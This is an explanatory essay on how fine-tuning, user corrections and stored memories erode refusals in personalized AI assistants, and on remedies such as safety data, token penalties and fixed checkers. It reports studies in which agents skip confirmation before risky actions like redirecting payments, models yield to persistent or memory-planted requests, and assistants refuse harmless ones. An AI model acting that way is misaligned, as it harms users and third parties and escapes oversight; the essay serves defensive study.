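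The finding goes back to Qi and colleagues' *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful responses. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 100 such examples can be enough to cause this. They fine-tuned two small open models on Alpaca, including copies they had first given extra safety training. The table shows how often each version complied with a set of harmful requests, as judged by a language model.

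| Model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, extra safety training | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, extra safety training | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |

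The LoRA columns matter most for personal learning because a developer would usually give each user an adapter. With 100 examples, which one active user could plausibly supply, only the Llama model with extra safety training got clearly worse. With 5,000 examples, three of the four models got clearly worse, and the ordinary Qwen model barely changed.

The results for training all the weights partly reflect a harsh training procedure. After 5,000 examples, Llama's score on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, fell from 68.6 to 28.0 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. With LoRA, the score was still 65.3 percent when the model complied with 44.8 percent of the harmful requests. The LoRA result is therefore better evidence that refusals are more fragile than knowledge.

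Harmless training doesn't always weaken safety behavior. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to teach Qwen 2.5 7B to sort news articles by topic, and the model's rate of harmful answers on the HarmBench test rose only from 7 to 8 percent. They used a lower learning rate and fewer passes through the data, and sorting articles is a much narrower task than following instructions. The damage evidently depends on both the data and the settings.

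None of these studies trained a model on one person's corrections, so applying their results to the manager is an inference. There are reasons to expect both less damage to safety and more. One reason to expect less is that an edited email keeps most of the model's own words, which may make it safer to train on. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that training Llama 3.2 1B on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions did much less damage than training it on the answers in those datasets.

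One person's corrections are repetitive. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, sorted the Alpaca dataset into groups of similar examples and trained Llama 2 7B on 100 from a group that asked for lists. This weakened the model's safety guardrails more than training on 100 examples that an earlier method had chosen for their resemblance to harmful data. A hundred corrections to supplier emails might be similar enough to cause the same problem.

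### Why refusals break so easily

Guo, Chen and colleagues argue that a damaged model still detects harmful requests, but that this no longer controls its answer. They measured how sensitive the model's refusals were to small changes in its weights. After training on 100 examples, this sensitivity had risen 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. Internal signals for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but signals for complying became even stronger.

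The best evidence for this account is how easily the researchers repaired the damage, since a model that could no longer detect harm probably couldn't recover so quickly. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero. Making the safety-trained Llama begin its answers with "I'm sorry" cut its rate of harmful answers from 85.7 to 34.9 percent without further training.

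Another of their tests is less informative. They copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9 percent of the safe model's preference for refusing. But the final layer's activity almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would have restored that preference no matter where the damage started.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the damage during training. They trained a copy of each model on harmful answers and recorded the change in its weights, V, as a "danger direction." Then they trained the original model on harmless data and measured how far it had moved in that direction after t steps:

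drift(t) = ⟨θₜ − θ₀, V⟩ / ‖V‖

In this formula, θ₀ is the model's starting weights, θₜ is its weights after t steps, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. Drift increased throughout training for all three models on both datasets. As Qwen3-8B's drift rose from 0 to 6, its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Drift then rose more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. If personal adapters behave the same way, an adapter could pass its safety tests for months and then fail them after a few more corrections.

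In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found that the training examples that most weakened safety behavior were those that called for the largest changes to the weights. These were often questions with a very short correct answer that the model would have answered at length. Training on them moved the model back toward its behavior before safety training. The manager's three-sentence emails might have a similar effect on a model that tends to write four paragraphs.

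Hsiung and colleagues propose that refusals are weakest when the later training data resembles the original safety data, but their evidence is mixed. After training on Alpaca, models with 5,000 safety examples similar to the Alpaca data gave harmful answers 44.7 percent of the time, compared with 39.7 percent for models with dissimilar examples. With 1,000 safety examples, randomly chosen ones led to more harmful answers than either similar or dissimilar ones.

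### When memories make a harmful request look innocent

Remembering details about a user can make a model less likely to refuse a dangerous request, even when its weights haven't changed. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this intent legitimation. In the paper's example, the assistant remembers that a user named Audrey likes hiking, so it interprets a dangerous request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions. An assistant without memories of her refuses the same request.

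The PS-Bench benchmark gives ten invented users harmless conversation histories. It tests five memory systems, each combined with five models. Each system selects what to store, then retrieves three memories for each request. The harmful requests come from existing safety tests and cover eight subjects, including self-harm, abuse and financial crime. An automatic detector, which the researchers checked against human judgments, counts the harmful answers.

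| Model | Harmful answers without memory | With memory, lowest to highest of five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Guo, Guo and colleagues summarize these results as relative increases of 15.8 to 243.7 percent, which are hard to interpret without the underlying rates of harmful answers. The smallest increase is GPT-4o mini's, from 23.1 to 26.8 percent with the memory system Mem0, and the largest is DeepSeek's, from 9.0 to 30.9 percent. With Mem0, DeepSeek's rate rose by 137.9 percent, but at 21.4 percent it was still lower than GPT-4o mini's. These averages combine topics with very different results. With one memory system, DeepSeek's rate of harmful answers about self-harm rose from 1.0 to 39.8 percent.

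The content of the memories mattered more than the amount. The researchers added harmless conversations about one theme, such as money trouble, depression or loneliness, and repeated the test with GPT-4o. Harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the subject of the request. For requests on other subjects, the rate of harmful answers stayed about the same or fell. Filtering out irrelevant memories therefore can't solve the problem, because the relevant ones do the most harm.

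Rewording the requests to suit each user sharply raised Qwen3-235B's rate of harmful answers when the model had memories. Without memories, it handled the reworded requests about as well as the originals. The largest increase was for Deborah, an invented user who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant for emotional support. The smallest was for Evan, who mostly discussed daily routines.

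The researchers also tested a fix. Before answering, the assistant identifies any memories that might make the request seem legitimate, then adds a reminder not to use personal information to justify unsafe requests. The main results are for GPT-4o mini, the model that memory had affected least.

| Memory system | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Memory score before | Memory score after |
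|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% | 19.6% | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| MemU | 28.5% | 19.4% | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| A-Mem | 29.7% | 24.1% | 30.0 | 24.4 |

With MemOS and MemU, the assistant became safer than it had been without memory, and it could answer questions about past conversations almost as well as before the fix. With A-Mem, it lost almost a fifth of its memory score and was still slightly less safe than without memory. The fix is easy to add, but it depends on the same model to detect when its memories are misleading.

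*Beyond Similarity* proposes a small separate filter, MemGate, that weakens unsuitable memories before the model receives them. In an agent using GPT-4o mini, it cut successful attacks from 16.8 to 4.4 percent and slightly improved the memory score. The attackers in that test had planted a misleading background, such as a fictional project, so the result may not apply to sincere users like Audrey. A filter that examines each memory separately could also miss memories that are harmful only in combination, which *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes can happen in its account of a test called EvoBreak.

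### Newer models and the habit of not asking

The PS-Bench models date from 2024 and 2025. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a different safety behavior, checking with the user before a risky action. Agents did low-risk coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user objected with a line such as "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions.

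In a new session, the agent received a high-stakes task, such as changing where a payment would go. It should have asked the user or run an available check. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped this step in less than 1 percent of runs. With a note, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81 percent of runs and Opus in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from coding chores but had about as much effect on everyday tasks as on coding tasks.

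The notes were part of the problem, since 93 percent of the 599 that the researchers examined recorded broader permission than the user had given. But when the agents received the original conversation instead, they still skipped the check in 10 to 60 percent of runs. If the purchasing manager tells an agent to stop asking before it deletes old drafts, the agent could as a result pay a supplier's new bank account without verifying the change.

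Agents can also become less cautious without users objecting to their caution. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes an agent that stopped hiding login credentials after routine work accumulated in its memory and made handling them seem normal.

### Corrections that punish refusing

Suppose the manager asks for an email that threatens a supplier with a false accusation. The assistant answers, "I can't help with that," and the manager replies, "Stop lecturing me and write it." Software that looks for corrections could easily treat that reply as an ordinary complaint about a bad response.

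Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method, SDPO, can't by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, and that users could exploit continual personalization to steer a model toward unsafe behavior. For example, if the manager's reply lowers the probability of "can't" from 0.90 to 0.30, that word gets a score of ln(0.30/0.90), or −1.10, and training makes the refusal less likely. If the probability falls only to 0.89, the score is −0.01 and training barely changes the refusal. SDPO's safety therefore depends on how well the model resists pressure within a conversation, because training turns any concession into a lasting change in the model.

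Models often give in when users persist with harmful requests. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), every model that refused at first became much more likely to comply as a simulated user persisted. In the short conversations, nearly all responses were safe at the start, but only about 45 percent were safe by the 11th turn. The experiment involved no training, but a log of such conversations would show a refusal, a complaint and then a compliant answer, which looks just like a successful correction.

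Kleine Buening and colleagues tested SDPO mainly on instruction following, writing, math, coding and knowledge, so their main benchmarks don't show how much it affects refusals. They suggest adding safety principles to the prompt that contains the user's reaction, so that the model interprets the reaction in light of those principles.

Peng and colleagues report the closest measurement from real users. A few hundred complaints about justified refusals taught their smaller reward model to prefer answers over refusals. They didn't measure refusals in an assistant trained with that reward model, but such an assistant would presumably refuse less. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, an assistant trained on simulated users' approval learned to encourage drug use. Real users also sometimes praise a model for going along with improper requests, so the risk comes from praise as well as complaints.

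A developer could filter all complaints about refusals out of the training data. That would exclude the manager's demand for a threatening email, but it would also exclude complaints about needless refusals.

### Protecting refusals during training

Developers can limit the side effects of training on harmless data by adding safety examples, restricting how the model changes, or leaving out risky examples. The rates below come from different tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

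| Remedy | Model and training data | Harmful answers without it | Harmful answers with it | Cost in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 3% of the data safety examples | Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 32.3% | 21.7% | Quality score fell from 5.96 to 5.66 |
| Add safety examples with a secret trigger | Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 32.3% | 3.7% | Quality score fell from 5.96 to 5.26 |
| Hold safety-related words steady | Qwen 2.5 7B, news topics plus 10% harmful data | 95.0% | 13.5% | Accuracy fell from 89.9% to 89.1% |
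| Leave out examples that need large changes | Qwen 2.5 7B, four tasks in a row | 36.7% | 10.2% | 51% more computation |

The first two rows are from Hsiung and colleagues. The secret trigger is a phrase that training links to safe behavior, and the developer can add it to the prompt when the model is in use. Developers can also repair a model after tuning. Guo, Chen and colleagues needed only 50 safety examples to do this after training on 5,000 harmless ones, though one repaired model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. A low rate of harmful answers doesn't show whether a model has started refusing harmless requests.

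Adding safety examples to the training data works well when tuning weakens safety behavior by accident, but it did little in Williams and colleagues' therapy chats, where the feedback rewarded harmful responses.

The method in the third row, PACT, is from Wang, Shi and colleagues. They compared a safety-trained model with its original version and identified the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most in responses to harmful requests, such as "cannot" and "but." PACT then minimizes

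ordinary training loss + λ × (change in the relative probabilities of the safety tokens)

The number λ, which the researchers set to 3, determines how strongly the method resists changes to those tokens. All other tokens are free to change, so the model can still learn its new task. But the list also contains common words such as "I," "can" and "or," and holding them steady might interfere with a user's preferred style. The researchers didn't test this. On purely harmless news data, where there was little damage to prevent, PACT reduced harmful answers on HarmBench from 8 to 6 percent but lowered accuracy from 90.9 to 88.6 percent.

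Other restrictions protected models less consistently. Safe LoRA, which limits adapter updates to directions associated with safety training, protected Llama 3.1 8B in a math task with harmful data mixed in, but not Qwen 2.5 7B in the news task. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original model's overall behavior reduced Qwen's rate of harmful answers only from 36.7 to 33.5 percent.

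The last row shows Bach and colleagues' own method. For each batch of data, it calculates how much each example would change the weights and keeps the 20 percent of examples closest to the median. It reduced harmful answers in all three models they tested, although Llama 3.1 8B still gave harmful answers 18.3 percent of the time, down from 44.2 percent.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead score each example by how much it moves the model toward the danger direction and away from a corresponding safety direction. Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers 71.3 percent of the time after training on a high-risk group of 1,000 Dolly examples, and 2.6 percent after training on a low-risk group. Its scores also predicted which examples would make a version four times as large less safe, so a company could save compute by scoring examples with the smaller model.

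Discarding examples is practical for pooled training, where a company has millions of them. If the manager has made 100 corrections, Bach and colleagues' method would leave 20. It might also remove the most useful ones, since a correction that differs greatly from the model's usual writing requires a large change.

### Testing each personal version

Since no remedy works everywhere, a company could test every user's version of the model before releasing it, but a single test isn't enough. Fraser and colleagues trained two small models on generic data and tested 150 saved versions on 440 harmful requests. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, Llama 3.2 1B complied with between 73 and 82 percent of the requests, depending only on the random seed, the number that determines the order of the data and other chance elements of training. Results also varied when they repeated the test on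 the same model, more so for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

Some of this variation is unavoidable. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is 10 percent, a test of 440 independent requests will usually give a result between about 7 and 13 percent, so the company couldn't reliably tell whether an update had raised a user's rate from 10 to 12 percent. Testing a million users' adapters would also take 440 million answers for each round of updates. If the test failed 5 percent of safe versions, it would wrongly block 50,000 users' updates.

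A more practical plan is to test a sample of adapters thoroughly and give the rest a short test that detects only large failures. The test also has to include the user's memories, because PS-Bench found that models with memories failed in ways the same models didn't without them. Reading the notes can't replace testing, since Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues found that how broadly a note was worded didn't consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely.

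### A limit that user data can't move

The company could also keep personal learning out of the final safety decision. A separate model, the same for everyone, would judge each request and draft answer without access to the user's memories, and it would not be trained on any user's corrections. CAPTURE's fixed safety threshold follows the same principle. For agents, an ordinary program could require confirmation before every payment to a new account, whatever the agent's notes contain.

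This would protect against all three kinds of damage, because the checker stays the same even if the assistant's weights or memories change. But the protection is limited by the checker's accuracy. Without any memories, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5 percent of the PS-Bench requests, so a checker that made as many mistakes would still let many harmful answers through. Running the checker also adds cost and delay to every response.

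A checker without access to a user's stored memories can also miss danger that is apparent only from context. A question about a safe dose of sleeping pills is usually harmless, but it is more worrying from someone who talked about suicide the day before. The company could use personal information to tighten the limit but never to loosen it. Guo, Guo and colleagues recommend adapting protection to the user's level of risk, since users like Deborah were more exposed than users like Evan. However, people who mention depression might then get more refusals, which could teach them not to mention it.

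### When a refusal is wrong for a particular user

If personal information could only tighten a safety limit, the assistant would still refuse some people who have good reasons to ask. For example, a nurse may need to know how much of a sedative would stop a patient's breathing. If the assistant refuses, the nurse would be right to complain, and a system that ignores all complaints about refusals will keep making the same mistake.

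Some needless refusals don't depend on who is asking, and better safety training can reduce them for everyone. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on safety examples that contained a refusal statement, an explanation of the danger, or both. Models trained only on explanations refused fewer harmless requests and remained about as safe. Explanations specific to the request worked better than general ones, perhaps because they taught the model what made a request dangerous instead of which words to avoid.

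The nurse's question is different because the right answer may depend on the person's job. A memory containing "works as a nurse" isn't enough, since anyone can claim to be a nurse. *Beyond Similarity* found that planting such harmless-looking details, including false roles, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 3.1 percent to about 20 percent.

A verified job role would be harder to fake than one the user merely claims. A hospital could confirm its employees' roles through their work accounts, and the assistant's developer could permit detailed answers about medication for those accounts. The permission would have to be stored where neither the user nor the model can edit it, cover only certain subjects, and end when the employee leaves. A nurse's corrections could still change the length and style of the answers, but they couldn't extend the permission to other subjects.

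Verification has drawbacks too. It requires people to reveal more about themselves, and it excludes someone caring for a sick parent at home who has the same question but no hospital account. A verified nurse can also have bad intentions. If the information is already printed in the medicine's leaflet, answering everyone is probably better than checking credentials. Verification makes more sense when a detailed answer would help a professional but could seriously harm someone else.
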